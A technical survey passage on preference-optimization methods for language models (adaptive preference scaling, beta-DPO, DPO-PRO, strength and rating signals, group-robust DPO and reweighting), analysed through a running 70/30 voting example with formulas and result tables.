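MixDPO fits one distribution of strength to a whole dataset. An older method, Adaptive Preference Scaling, learns a separate strength for each preference pair during training. Hong, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, mainly for training reward models. They object that the Bradley-Terry model always converts a given preference probability into the same reward gap, such as 2.94 for a 95% preference. They wanted ambiguous pairs to have smaller gaps than the model gives them, and clear pairs to have larger ones.

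### Where the scale comes from

The derivation uses ideas from distributionally robust optimization, which trains a model against the least favorable data within some distance of the available data. The distance usually applies to a whole dataset, but Hong and colleagues apply it to one pair at a time.

Let $d$ be the reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. An imaginary opponent puts a share $p$ of its weight on a loss of $-d$ and the rest on a loss of zero. It pays a price $\tau_0$ for departing from an even split, and may not depart further than a limit $\rho_0$:

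$$\max_p\; -p\,d - \tau_0\,\mathrm{KL}(p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{KL}(p) \le \rho_0 .$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}(p) = \log 2 - H(p)$ measures the distance from an even split, and $H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$ is the entropy, which is highest at 50/50. A Lagrange multiplier turns the limit into an extra price, and $\tau$ is the total price. The opponent's best share is then $\sigma(-d/\tau)$. Substituting it gives, up to a constant, the loss

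$$\ell(d) = \min_{\tau_0 \le \tau \le \tau_{\max}} \big[-\tau \log\sigma(d/\tau) + \rho\,\tau\big], \qquad \rho = \rho_0 - \log 2 .$$

Hong and colleagues add the upper bound $\tau_{\max}$ to keep the scale finite. With $\tau$ fixed at 1, the loss is the Bradley-Terry loss plus a constant. With a larger $\tau$, the same probability corresponds to a larger gap.

For each pair it samples, the program holds the reward model fixed, starts $\tau$ at 1 and takes three to five Newton steps. The size of each step is the loss's slope in $\tau$ divided by its curvature. With $\rho = -0.5$ and a gap of 2, $\tau$ goes from 1 to 1.32, 1.43 and then 1.44. The program then updates the reward model using the final $\tau$. The search adds negligible computation because it involves one number and a convex function.

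### A jump at 80%

Suppose that a known share $p^*$ of people prefer one response. Hong and colleagues prove that the best gap is $\tau^* \log\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}$, and that $\tau^*$ sits at one of its two bounds. Once the gap is at its best value for a given $\tau$, the remaining loss is $(H(p^*) + \rho)\,\tau$. That is a straight line in $\tau$, so its lowest point is at one end: the lower bound if the entropy exceeds $-\rho$, and the upper bound if it falls short. With bounds of 0.1 and 5 and $\rho = -0.5$, the gaps are:

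| Share preferring the response | Bradley-Terry gap | Scale $\tau^*$ | Adaptive gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.1 | 0.085 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| 81% | 1.45 | 5 | 7.2 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 5 | 14.7 |

Raising the majority's share of the vote from 80% to 81% multiplies the reward gap by about 50. A pair's weight, taken with respect to the reward gap, is $\sigma(-d/\tau)$. For gaps between about 0.14 and 6.9 in either direction, the Newton steps lead to $\tau = |d|/1.39$, so the size of the gap doesn't affect the weight. Pairs the model ranks correctly all have a weight of 0.2, and pairs it ranks wrongly all have a weight of 0.8. (Under Bradley-Terry, the weights at a gap of 4 are 0.02 and 0.98.) The votes' opposing effects on the gap therefore balance in this range only if the votes split 80 to 20. Training pushes the gap beyond 6.9 if the majority is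 larger than that, and below 0.14 if it is smaller.

In the 70/30 example, at a gap of 1, the 70 votes for A push the gap up with a combined force of 14 and the 30 votes for B pull it down with a combined force of 24, so it shrinks. It keeps shrinking until $\tau$ reaches its lower bound, and the gap settles at 0.085.

Hong and colleagues also built a DPO version, in which the margin replaces the reward gap and $\tau$ takes the place of $1/\beta$. With a margin of 0.085, a model that started out equally likely to write A or B would write A 1.09 times for every B, compared with 4,800 times under DPO with $\beta$ at 0.1. The small margin helps if the voters form two camps, but not if they all mildly prefer A. A camp of 19 that preferred B would fare far worse than a camp of 30, because the margin would be 7.2 and the model would write A about 1,400 times for every B.

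### Three constants and one vote

The scale adapts by itself only after a designer has chosen $\tau_0$, $\tau_{\max}$ and $\rho_0$. Hong and colleagues fixed $\tau_0$ at 0.1, searched over the other two, and found that $\rho_0$ mattered most. The jump occurs at about 72% in their best setting for summarization and about 66% in their best setting for dialogue. A 70/30 pair falls between the two, so its margin would be 0.085 under the summarization setting and 4.24 under the dialogue setting. A variant with a quadratic penalty on $\tau$ removes both the jump and the upper bound, but still requires a choice of $\rho_0$.

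The proposition also assumes that the share $p^*$ is known, but most datasets have only one judgment per pair. With only one judgment, $\tau$ depends only on the model's current gap. A 4-point gap gives a scale of 2.9 whether the vote matches the model's ranking or contradicts it. So a large $\tau$ means the model already separates the two responses widely, which it may have learned from other people's votes on other prompts.

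Hong and colleagues do show that the scales carry some information. In the summarization data, annotators rated their confidence from 1 to 4, and pairs with higher confidence had larger scales on average. Since the scale follows the model's margin, it should be compared with the margin of an ordinary DPO model, which may track confidence just as well.

### Robots and Llama-2

The robotics experiments used three simulated bodies that learn to move. The program computed each label from the simulator's true reward, so the labels contained no errors or disagreements. The table gives the highest return, averaged over ten random seeds, for settings chosen by return and for settings chosen by how accurately the reward model predicted preferences.

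| Task | Bradley-Terry, picked by return | Adaptive, picked by return | Bradley-Terry, picked by accuracy | Adaptive, picked by accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,724 | 2,875 | 2,621 | 2,865 |
| Ant | 2,918 | 3,177 | 2,751 | 3,009 |
| Hopper | 1,325 | 1,692 | 745 | 1,135 |

The adaptive loss wins in every case, although in the first comparison the two kinds of reward model predicted preferences about equally well. When the researchers compared stretches of 25 steps instead of single steps, the gains shrank on every task, to between 4% and 16% when settings were picked by return and between 2% and 29% when they were picked by accuracy. For Ant and Hopper, the best upper bound in the first comparison was 1, and with that bound the loss is identical to Bradley-Terry for any gap beyond about 0.94. The gains on those two tasks therefore can't come from stretching clear preferences,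 which is part of the explanation given for the method.

For language, the team trained Llama-2 7B on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's HH dialogues. Claude 2 compared the trained models' responses to 800 held-out prompts with those of the fine-tuned starting model. The adaptive version of DPO had a higher win rate than DPO on both tasks. With the quadratic penalty, its win rate on dialogue was 56.0%, against 53.4% for DPO, a difference of about one standard error. Both models predicted held-out human choices correctly only about 54% of the time, so neither had learned much about individual pairs.

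### One β per batch

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, also vary the rate at which margins convert into probabilities, but they do it for a batch of pairs at a time and in the opposite direction. Let $M$ be a pair's margin times the default $\beta_0$ of 0.1, $\bar M$ the average of $M$ over the batch, and $M_0$ its running average over training. Then

$$\beta_{\text{batch}} = \big[1 + \alpha(\bar M - M_0)\big]\,\beta_0 ,$$

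where the designer picks $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. A batch with wide margins gets a larger $\beta$, and a larger $\beta$ lowers the margin at which training settles. Adaptive Preference Scaling does the reverse, since wide gaps raise $\tau$ and $\tau$ corresponds to $1/\beta$.

Hong and colleagues take a wide gap to mean a clear preference that the model should express more strongly, while Wu and colleagues take it to mean an easy pair from which the model has little left to learn and on which it might overfit. Wu and colleagues point to an experiment with HH, where the two responses are usually close in quality, and a synthetic version in which a weaker model wrote the rejected response. Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the win rate from 42% to 33% on the original data, but a higher $\beta$ tended to help on the synthetic data. This supports using a different $\beta$ for different datasets.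 It is weaker support for the formula, because the formula depends on what the model has learned so far and not on the quality of the responses.

With $\alpha$ at 0.5, a batch whose average $M$ is one point above the running mean gets a $\beta$ of 0.15, and a batch one point below gets 0.05. A 70/30 pair would have a target margin of 5.6 in the first batch and 16.9 in the second, only because the other pairs in the batch were different.

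The method also drops a fifth of each batch and is more likely to keep pairs whose $M$ is close to the mean. A pair whose label the model strongly contradicts is therefore more likely to be dropped, whether the label is a mistake or a minority preference. On HH with Pythia-2.8B, GPT-4 preferred the model's response to the dataset's chosen one 51.5% of the time after standard DPO, 55.2% with the batch-level $\beta$ alone, 53.4% with the filter alone and 57.1% with both. With the smallest model, the filter accounted for most of the gain.

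Wu and colleagues also tried a separate $\beta$ for each pair, which did much worse than DPO. On a mix with 40% synthetic pairs, the win rate was 29.2% for DPO, 34.9% for the batch-level version and 16.8% for the pair-level version. They blame outliers, which is plausible. Taken literally, their formula makes $\beta$ negative when a pair's $M$ is more than $1/\alpha$ below the mean, and the model would then learn the opposite of the recorded choice. The failure may be specific to this rule. In *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) adjust $\beta$ for each pair based on how the model's implied preference responds to small changes in $\beta$, and they report better chatbot results than DPO.

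### Doubting the preference probability

A third approach keeps $\beta$ fixed and treats the vote share itself as unreliable. In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) call their method DPO-PRO. It starts from an estimate $q$ of the probability that people prefer A, and lets an opponent shift that probability in whichever direction hurts the model more. If the model leans towards A, the shifted value is

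$$\hat p = q - \sqrt{\rho\, q(1-q)} ,$$

with zero as the floor, and training proceeds as if $\hat p$ were the true share. (This $\rho$ is a separate constant that sets the size of the shift.) The shift is largest near an even split and vanishes as $q$ approaches 0 or 1.

With $\rho$ at 0.1, a 70% share becomes 55.5%. The margin settles at 2.2 instead of 8.5, and a model that started neutral writes A about 9 times for every B. Any vote closer than about 65/35 leaves the margin at exactly zero, and the margin doesn't jump when the vote passes that point. No preference ends up stronger than under DPO.

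The method needs a value of $q$ strictly between 0 and 1, which can come from several votes, repeated queries to a language model or a reward model's scores. If a pair has a single vote, $q$ is 0 or 1, so the shift is zero and DPO-PRO is identical to DPO. Kim and colleagues suggest replacing 1 with a slightly smaller number in that case, but this gives every pair the same amount of doubt.

In their main experiment, the researchers used a reward model to supply $q$ for the UltraFeedback dataset, then corrupted it by mixing in the reverse preference. The figures are win rates against the dataset's preferred responses, judged by the same reward model.

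| Method | No noise | 30% reversed | 60% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8 | 28.2 | 21.8 |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho = 0.008$ | 32.6 | 27.8 | 22.0 |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho = 0.1$ | 27.2 | 27.0 | 24.1 |

Kim and colleagues write that DPO-PRO leads at every noise level on this measure, but at 30% it trails DPO. Its clearest advantage is at 60%, where the corrupted data favor the worse response more often than not. Every corrupted $q$ then lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so with $\rho$ at 0.1 the loss is lowest when the model doesn't move from its starting point on any pair. DPO-PRO does better here because it learns almost nothing from misleading data. This protects the model, but it doesn't show that the method distinguishes doubtful preferences from sound ones.

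### Asking how strong the preference is

Annotators can also report the strength, for instance by marking a response as "slightly better" or "significantly better". Developers have mostly used hand-set rules to turn these grades into training signals. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe three such rules in *Beyond Binary Preferences*. Meta's Llama 2 team subtracted an offset of 3, 2, 1 or 0 from the reward gap, depending on the grade, so that the model had to score the responses in strongly graded pairs further apart. The HelpSteer2 team multiplied the loss by 3, 2 or 1. A third rule treats the grades as probabilities from 0.95 down to 0.65.

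The choice of rule can determine whether A or B wins. Suppose that in the 70/30 example, all 70 supporters of A call it slightly better, and all 30 supporters of B call B significantly better.

| Rule | A vote | B vote | Fitted gap, A over B | Implied probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore grades | – | – | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Offset | 1 | 3 | 1.31 | 0.79 |
| Multiplier | 1 | 3 | −0.25 | 0.44 |
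| Probability | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.54 |

The multiplier makes the minority's choice win the pair, while the offset strengthens the majority. An offset can't raise a vote's weight above 1, so the A votes, which start at 0.3, have more room to rise than the B votes, which start at 0.7. There are also more A votes.

Afsharrad and colleagues replace such rules with ordinal regression, a standard method for ordered categories. The model learns a reward gap for each pair and a set of thresholds that divide the gaps into grades. Its predicted grade was within one level of the recorded grade for about 85% of held-out pairs. But all annotators share the same thresholds, so the method assumes that "slightly better" means the same thing to everyone.

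Grades do carry information about the strength of a preference, in the sense of how consistently a person makes the same choice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They chose the same side in 34 of the 46 cases they had first graded "much better" (74%), and in 59% of those they had graded "slightly better", though the sample is small. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that many annotations express no settled preference at all, and proposes measuring a person's consistency directly, which requires paying for the same judgment more than once.

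### Money and ratings

Consistency doesn't measure how much a choice matters. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no algorithm working from choices alone can always find the model a person would like best. If one model is better on a first prompt and another is better on a second, a person who cares mostly about the first prompt will make the same choices as a person who cares mostly about the second. Any algorithm must then give both people the same model, which is the wrong model for one of them.

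To fix this, they ask annotators how much they would pay to swap one response for the other, and fit $\beta$ times the margin to that amount by least squares. If the 70 supporters of A would each pay 1 and the 30 supporters of B would each pay 3, the average is 0.2 in favor of B. Five annotators gave more than 25,000 of these judgments, and reported that each took 6 to 10% longer than simply choosing a response.

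In a simplified test, the researchers asked people which of two models they preferred overall when the models differed on only three prompts. Training on stated payments picked the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, against 83.3% for DPO. In full training, the two methods favored the better response about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). Weighting each held-out pair by its stated payment widened the difference to 56.7% against 52.8%. DPO did better on pairs that differed only in style. Some loss on those pairs would be expected, since training on payments gives more weight to pairs people care about.

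Numerical ratings are a cheaper substitute. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, assume that each pair comes with a rating gap $g$, the rating of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. One of their methods, RDPO, shifts the DPO loss by this gap, and another, ML-RDPO, adds a squared error to it:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta m - \frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\,g\Big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad -\log\sigma(\beta m) + \frac{(g - \beta m)^2}{2V} .$$

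Larger values of $\beta_1$ and $V$ mean less trust in the ratings, and both losses approach DPO as these constants grow. If 100 people split 70/30 and a single outside rater scores A one point higher than B, RDPO with $\beta_1 = \beta$ moves the fitted gap from 0.85 to 1.85.

Viano and colleagues prove that accurate ratings let a model learn from fewer pairs. Choices reveal little about the size of large reward gaps, since the better response is chosen 99.3% of the time when the gap is 5 and 99.97% of the time when it is 8. The known guarantees for learning from choices alone therefore worsen exponentially with the largest reward, while the guarantee for ML-RDPO worsens only with the square of that reward and the variance of the ratings. With poor ratings, both RDPO and ML-RDPO match DPO's guarantee if the designer sets their constants well, which for RDPO requires knowing how wrong the ratings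 are.

The experiments broadly agree with the theory. Across three language models and two benchmarks, RDPO had the best win rate in three of six tests, and ML-RDPO in two. When the researchers swapped the scores of up to 30% of pairs, RDPO's performance held steady with $\beta_1$ at 1/10 but deteriorated quickly at 1/40. ML-RDPO still beat DPO when half the ratings were missing. All the ratings came from GPT-4, so these tests don't show what happens when raters disagree. The theory also assumes a single true reward and treats any departure from it as error.

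Ratings can also determine the amount of disagreement. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) give every response an average reward and a spread. Choices alone can't separate the two, just as they can't separate scale from utility in MixDPO. Two coarse labels per response, such as whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is good, are enough to determine both. In their experiments, too, reward models and language models supplied the labels.

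### Scales that differ from person to person

Human ratings are harder to compare. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), pairs of trained annotators scored the same responses from 1 to 5, using a shared rubric and a reference answer. They gave identical scores 52% of the time and differed by more than two points 17% of the time, and they agreed more on poor answers than on good ones. If one annotator often says "significantly better" and another almost never does, a multiplier rule gives the first more influence even when their preferences are equally strong.

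To remove differences in how people use money as a scale, Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's payments by that annotator's standard deviation. This also removes any real difference in how much people care, so an annotator who finds nearly all the pairs trivial ends up with as much influence as one who finds many of them important.

*ResponseRank* takes any signal of preference strength, such as how quickly someone answered, and ranks comparisons only against others from the same annotator or a similarly uniform group, so it doesn't have to compare people's scales. The reward model then learns score gaps between responses that follow the order of each ranking, with a zero fixed at the bottom so that preferred responses score higher than rejected ones. In simulations where annotators answered at different speeds, the method matched Bradley-Terry's accuracy with 61 to 83% of the data.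 It needs annotator identifiers and several judgments from each person. In the 70/30 example everyone votes once, so each ranking contains a single comparison and the loss reduces to Bradley-Terry.

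## Group Robust Preference Optimization: weights from known group membership

Some preference datasets, such as PRISM, include subgroup labels, and opinion surveys usually report results by country. A developer with these labels can give more weight to pairs from groups that the model fits badly. Group Robust Preference Optimization (Ramesh et al., 2024) does this for DPO, adjusting the group weights throughout training.

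Group Robust Preference Optimization shares the initials GRPO with Group Relative Policy Optimization, a much better known reinforcement learning technique from DeepSeek. In DeepSeek's technique, a "group" is a batch of responses the model has written to one prompt, not a group of people, and training compares each response's score with the batch average. "Group-robust training" is a less confusing short name for the method that weights annotators' groups.

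### A game between the model and the group weights

Let $L_g$ be the average DPO loss over the pairs from group $g$. Where ordinary DPO minimizes the average over all pairs, group-robust training minimizes the worst-group loss:

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta) \;=\; \min_\theta \max_{\alpha} \sum_{g=1}^{K} \alpha_g L_g(\theta),$$

where $K$ is the number of groups and the weights $\alpha_g$ are non-negative and sum to 1. The two sides are equal because the weighted sum is largest when all the weight is on the group with the highest loss. The right-hand side is easier to train on, since the weights can shift gradually instead of jumping from one group to another. It describes a game in which one player adjusts the model to lower the weighted loss and the other adjusts the weights to raise it.

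Each training step draws one pair at random. If the pair comes from group $g$ and has loss $\ell$, the program first updates that group's weight:

$$\alpha_g \leftarrow \alpha_g \exp\!\left(\eta\,\frac{N \ell}{N_g}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs in the dataset, $N_g$ the number from the group and $\eta$ a step size. It then divides all the group weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again, and updates the model on the drawn pair with the loss multiplied by $c_g = N\alpha_g/N_g$. Pairs from a small group come up less often, but the factor $N/N_g$ makes each one count for more. Over many steps, a group's weight therefore grows according to its average loss, whatever its size.

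In the 70/30 example with two camps, DPO settles at a margin of 8.5, where a vote for A has a loss of 0.36 and a vote for B a loss of 1.20. Both camps start with a weight of 0.5, and $\eta$ is 0.1. If the program draws a vote for B, the exponent is 0.1 × 100 × 1.20 / 30 = 0.40, which raises the B camp's weight to 0.5 × 1.49 = 0.75. Dividing by the new total of 1.25 leaves 0.60 for the B camp and 0.40 for the A camp. The multiplier is then 100 × 0.60 / 30 = 2, so the vote's own weight doubles from 0.07 to 0.14. If the program had drawn a vote for A instead, the A camp's weight would have risen only to 0.51, and the multiplier of 0.73 would have reduced the vote's own weight from 0.03 to 0.022.

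A simpler remedy is to weight groups by inverse size. This fixes every $\alpha_g$ at $1/K$, so the multiplier is $N/(K N_g)$, which is 0.71 for each A vote and 1.67 for each B vote. (Fixing $\alpha_g$ at $N_g/N$ gives a multiplier of 1 and ordinary DPO.) Inverse-size weighting corrects for unequal numbers of pairs but doesn't account for how well the model fits them, so a small group gains weight even if the model already fits it well, and a large group loses weight even if the model fits it badly.

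Ramesh and colleagues prove that, when training changes only the model's final layer, the game has a stable solution and their algorithm approaches it. After $T$ steps, the remaining error is at most proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$. The bound also loosens as the smallest group's share of the data shrinks, so a dataset whose smallest group supplies 1% of the pairs needs ten times as many steps for the same guarantee as one whose smallest group supplies 10%.

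### The 70/30 example, with and without group names

Ramesh and colleagues add the name or number of the annotator's group to the prompt. In the two-camp version of the example, the 70 votes for A and the 30 votes for B then belong to different prompts, each with its own margin. Training pushes one margin towards A and the other towards B, so each camp gets the response it prefers. The weights affect how fast each camp's margin grows, but they contribute little to this result because ordinary DPO on the same prompts would also separate the camps.

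Without the group's name in the prompt, both camps share one margin, and lowering one camp's loss raises the other's. The larger loss is smallest when the two are equal, at a margin of zero. Compared with DPO, the B camp's loss falls from 1.20 to 0.69, the A camp's rises from 0.36 to 0.69, and the average over all hundred votes rises from 0.61 to 0.69. The group weights settle at one half each, so a B vote counts 7/3 times as much as an A vote.

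At a margin of zero, the model's implied preference between A and B is even, but if the starting model wrote A fifty times for every B, the trained model still does. The margin also doesn't depend on the size of the groups. It would be zero even if 99 people preferred A and one preferred B, as long as the labels put that one person in a separate group.

Inverse-size weighting also gives a margin of zero here, because each camp is unanimous. The two rules give different margins when groups are internally divided. Suppose the hundred votes come from two groups of 50 that both favor A, one by 40 to 10 and the other by 30 to 20. Inverse-size weighting leaves the margin at 8.5 because the groups are the same size. Under the worst-group rule, the more divided group has the higher loss at every positive margin, so its votes alone determine the target margin, which falls to 4.1.

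### Simulated groups

The first experiments use no language model. Ramesh and colleagues simulated two groups choosing among eight actions and gave each group a formula for the reward of an action. They generated 300 pairs, marked the action with the higher reward as preferred, and repeated every test with 20 random seeds. The groups differed in one of three ways:

- **Size.** One group supplied 20% of the pairs and the other 80%.
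- **Difficulty.** The groups were equally large, but one group's pairs contrasted an action with the most distant alternative and the other's with the nearest, which makes the better action harder to identify.
- **Both at once.**

The researchers applied the group weights to DPO and to Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a variant that replaces DPO's loss with $(m - \frac{1}{2\beta})^2$, which pulls every margin towards the same finite target. When the groups differed only in size, group-robust training did at best slightly better than inverse-size weighting, and in one design the IPO version only matched it. When the groups differed only in difficulty, inverse-size weighting was identical to ordinary training, while group-robust training reached a lower worst-group loss. Group-robust training also had the lowest worst-group loss when the groups differed in both. The paper shows these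 results in charts without stating the values.

In the main design, both groups give every action the same reward. The published formulas swap the order of the features between groups, but they also swap the importance each group attaches to them, so the two swaps cancel. A conflict arises only because the model has one set of coefficients for features that arrive in two different orders. The test therefore shows that the method can handle uneven data, but it is little evidence of how the method handles opposing preferences.

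In an appendix experiment, the groups disagree about how important the same features are, and the model can't tell the groups apart. When the groups also differed in difficulty, the IPO version of group-robust training reached a lower worst-group loss than ordinary IPO but chose worse actions for the worst-off group. Ramesh and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. The weakness may be specific to IPO, since the DPO version still chose the best actions of all the methods, but the result shows that a lower worst-group loss doesn't guarantee better actions.

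### Survey answers from five countries

To test the method on real opinions, the team trained Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, with data from GlobalOpinionQA, which contains 2,554 multiple-choice survey questions and the percentage of people in each country who chose each answer. They used 572 questions answered in Nigeria, 570 in Egypt, 376 in India, 309 in China and 712 in Japan. Each prompt named the country and asked for its people's opinion, and the model had to reply with the letter of an answer. The preferred response was the country's most popular answer, and the rejected response was chosen at random from the others.

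This construction discards most of what the survey measured. If 70% of Nigerians chose A and 30% chose B, the training data would contain one pair in which "people in Nigeria" prefer A, with no record of the other 30%. A 51 to 49 split would produce the same kind of pair. The rejected answer can be a close second or one that hardly anybody chose, so some pairs are much harder than others by chance. Because the prompt names the country, different countries' preferences never conflict on the same prompt and compete only for the capacity of a shared network.

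Averaged over five seeds, group-robust IPO had a lower loss in the worst-fitted country than ordinary IPO and ranked more of that country's pairs correctly. Judging by the charts, the gain in accuracy was a few percentage points. The team held out 10% of each country's questions for testing, or 71 for Japan and 31 for China. With about 70 questions and an accuracy near 70%, the standard error of a single run is more than five percentage points. Testing both methods on the same questions reduces the noise in the comparison, but the result is still tentative.

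The losses also suggest that neither model got close to its target. With a $\beta$ of 0.01, IPO's target margin is 50 and its initial loss is 2,500. The worst-country losses after training were roughly 1,600 to 2,000, which implies typical margins of only 5 to 10.

Some of group-robust IPO's advantage over ordinary IPO may come from tuning. Group-robust IPO used twice the learning rate of ordinary IPO, and each rate was the best the team found for that method. The team also cut the learning rate when the loss stopped improving, using the worst country's loss for group-robust IPO and the average loss for ordinary IPO. A run of ordinary IPO tuned for the worst country would have shown how much the group weights add.

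The model did worst on groups 2 and 5 before preference training, and the algorithm raised their weights and lowered the others. If the numbering follows the order in which Ramesh and colleagues list the countries, these groups are Egypt and Japan, and inverse-size weighting would have moved weight away from a country that the model fitted badly. Japan has the most data of the five, so each Japanese pair would have had a multiplier of 0.71, compared with 1.64 for each Chinese pair. The team didn't include inverse-size weighting in this experiment, so the algorithm's advantage over it in such cases remains untested on real data.

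### What group labels leave out

Labels can miss the division that matters, as in the college-advice example. Suppose the labels in the 70/30 example give each voter's age, and young and old voters each split 35 to 15. Both groups then have the same loss at every margin, so the worst-group loss equals the average loss and the margin stays at 8.5. The thirty people who prefer B gain nothing, although the developer's figures show two equally well-served groups.

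Wrong labels weaken the method more gradually. If 20% of each camp is labeled as the other, the group labeled B contains 24 votes for B and 14 for A. With the group named in the prompt, the model still favors B for that group, but less strongly than if the votes were unanimous. Without group names, the margin is still zero, because most votes in the B group are for B. Once more than 30% of the labels are wrong, most votes in that group are for A, and the margin turns positive.

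The worst-group rule also doesn't distinguish a neglected group from an inconsistent one. For example, suppose prompts name two groups, one whose votes split 55 to 45 on every pair and another whose votes split 95 to 5. Even a perfect fit leaves the first group with a loss of 0.688. The second group starts at 0.693, so once its loss has fallen by 0.005, fitting it better no longer improves the objective. Meanwhile, the first group's weight keeps growing, and the updates for the second shrink. In practice, training would probably fit the second group partially before the weights became so uneven, but a noisy group can take up a large share of the training for no benefit.

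A model that relies on group labels needs them when it is used as well as in training. Someone has to ask users for their group or guess it, and a user from Egypt then gets the answer most popular among Egyptians, even if that user disagrees with it. Where labels don't exist, Ramesh and colleagues suggest finding groups by clustering or by consulting experts. Other methods don't use groups and instead give more weight to any example the model fits badly.

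### The cost to the average

Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that worst-case methods often improve the worst group at the expense of the average or the best group, and that their own method has no significant advantage when groups are equal in size and difficulty. In *STaR-DRO*, a study from another field, Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) measured a loss in the average. They trained Llama models to label passages in messages between patients and clinicians, with nine kinds of communication as the groups. On the three smaller models, standard worst-group training lowered the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 1.91 points at one level of labeling and 1.64 at another.

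They blame the fixed total of the group weights, which forces other groups' weights down when one rises, and updates that react to random variation in a single batch. Their version smooths each group's loss over time and gives extra weight only to groups that stay difficult, without reducing the weight of the others. It improved both scores at all four sizes of Llama. However, the groups are types of label and each passage has a correct answer, so giving one group more weight need not make another group's answer wrong, whereas it would in the 70/30 example without group names.

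The remedy that Ramesh and colleagues offer is a compromise between the two objectives:

$$(1-\chi)\sum_g \mu_g L_g + \chi \max_g L_g .$$

The designer chooses $\chi$ between 0 and 1 and also the fixed weights $\mu_g$. With two camps, no group names in the prompt, and $\mu_g$ equal to each camp's share of the votes, the outcomes are:

| $\chi$ | Margin | Loss, A camp | Loss, B camp | Average loss |
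|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (DPO) | 8.5 | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 0.46 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| 0.2 | 2.4 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| 0.29 or more | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

A $\chi$ of 0.1 lowers the B camp's loss by 0.21 and raises the average loss by only 0.01. If the starting model was equally likely to write either response, the trained model writes A about 11 times for every B at a $\chi$ of 0.2, compared with 4,800 times under DPO. Raising $\chi$ above 0.29 makes no further difference. If the designer sets both $\mu_g$ to one half, the margin is zero for every $\chi$.

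In the simulations, $\chi = 0$ corresponded to inverse-size weighting, and raising $\chi$ lowered the worst-group loss but increased the average loss. Ramesh and colleagues leave the choice of $\chi$ for particular applications to future work. That choice depends partly on how much a majority should give up, which can't be determined from the preference data.

### When reweighting narrows a gap by making one group worse

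Group-robust IPO also reduced the difference between the best and worst countries' losses. That sounds like progress, but a gap can narrow because the better-served group gets worse. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, measured this effect in simulated medical data, where a classifier predicts whether a person has a condition. They used an older weighting scheme in which the weight depends on both the group and the outcome:

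$$w = \frac{P(\text{group})\,P(\text{outcome})}{P(\text{group and outcome})}.$$

These weights make group and outcome statistically independent in the training data. In one condition, prevalence was 13.5% in a 20% minority and 10% in everyone else. Over 3,000 simulated datasets, reweighting raised the share of the minority's cases that the classifier missed from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 minority members. This increase accounted for about three quarters of the reduction in the gap between the groups' miss rates. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not have detected the increase.

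The small group suffers most because the weights pull each group's prevalence towards the overall prevalence, which mainly reflects the large group. Ionescu and colleagues assumed the labels were accurate. But where doctors underdiagnose a minority, its recorded prevalence may be too low, and the same weights might correct the error.

In the 70/30 example, the older scheme gives each A vote a weight of 0.7 and each B vote a weight of 0.3. The fitted probability of A rises to 84% and the margin to 16.9, so the minority fares worse than under DPO. This result doesn't carry over directly to group-robust training, whose multipliers depend on a group's loss and size and not on which response its members chose. But it shows that the effect of "reweighting by group" depends heavily on the formula used.

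### Reward models that learn from group specialists

In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) set the stricter goal of helping minorities without making any group worse off. This is impossible with one shared margin in the 70/30 example, because every change to the margin hurts one of the camps. Their reward models avoid the conflict by taking as input a learned vector for each user and some of that user's past choices.

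PAFO first trains a reward model on everyone's pairs, and in practice this model favors the majority. For each minority group, it then trains a copy of the model further on that group's pairs to produce a specialist. A final model is trained on all the pairs to match both the recorded choice and the score gap between the two responses given by the specialist for that user's group. The group labels serve only to pick the specialist, so the final model doesn't need them after training.

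The researchers defined the groups by how common a preference is, not by demographics. In one dataset, DSP, they assigned each user one of five preference types, three of which had 5% of users each. In the other, Personal-LLM, the minority was the 15% of users whose preferences had the least support. The table gives the percentage of pairs each reward model ranked correctly.

| Method | DSP, minority | DSP, majority | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority |
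|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 31.5 | 78.8 | 56.7 | 87.9 |
| With user vectors | 69.7 | 78.4 | 70.3 | 89.3 |
| With user vectors and extra minority weight | 72.7 | 76.4 | 73.3 | 90.1 |
| PAFO | 74.5 | 78.7 | 75.0 | 91.1 |

On DSP, giving minority pairs extra weight raises the minority's score by three points and lowers the majority's by two. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that reweighting methods move errors around instead of removing them, but on Personal-LLM the same reweighting helped both groups. PAFO does better than reweighting in every column. The comparison doesn't include group-robust training, so it's unclear whether weights that adapt during training would have matched PAFO.

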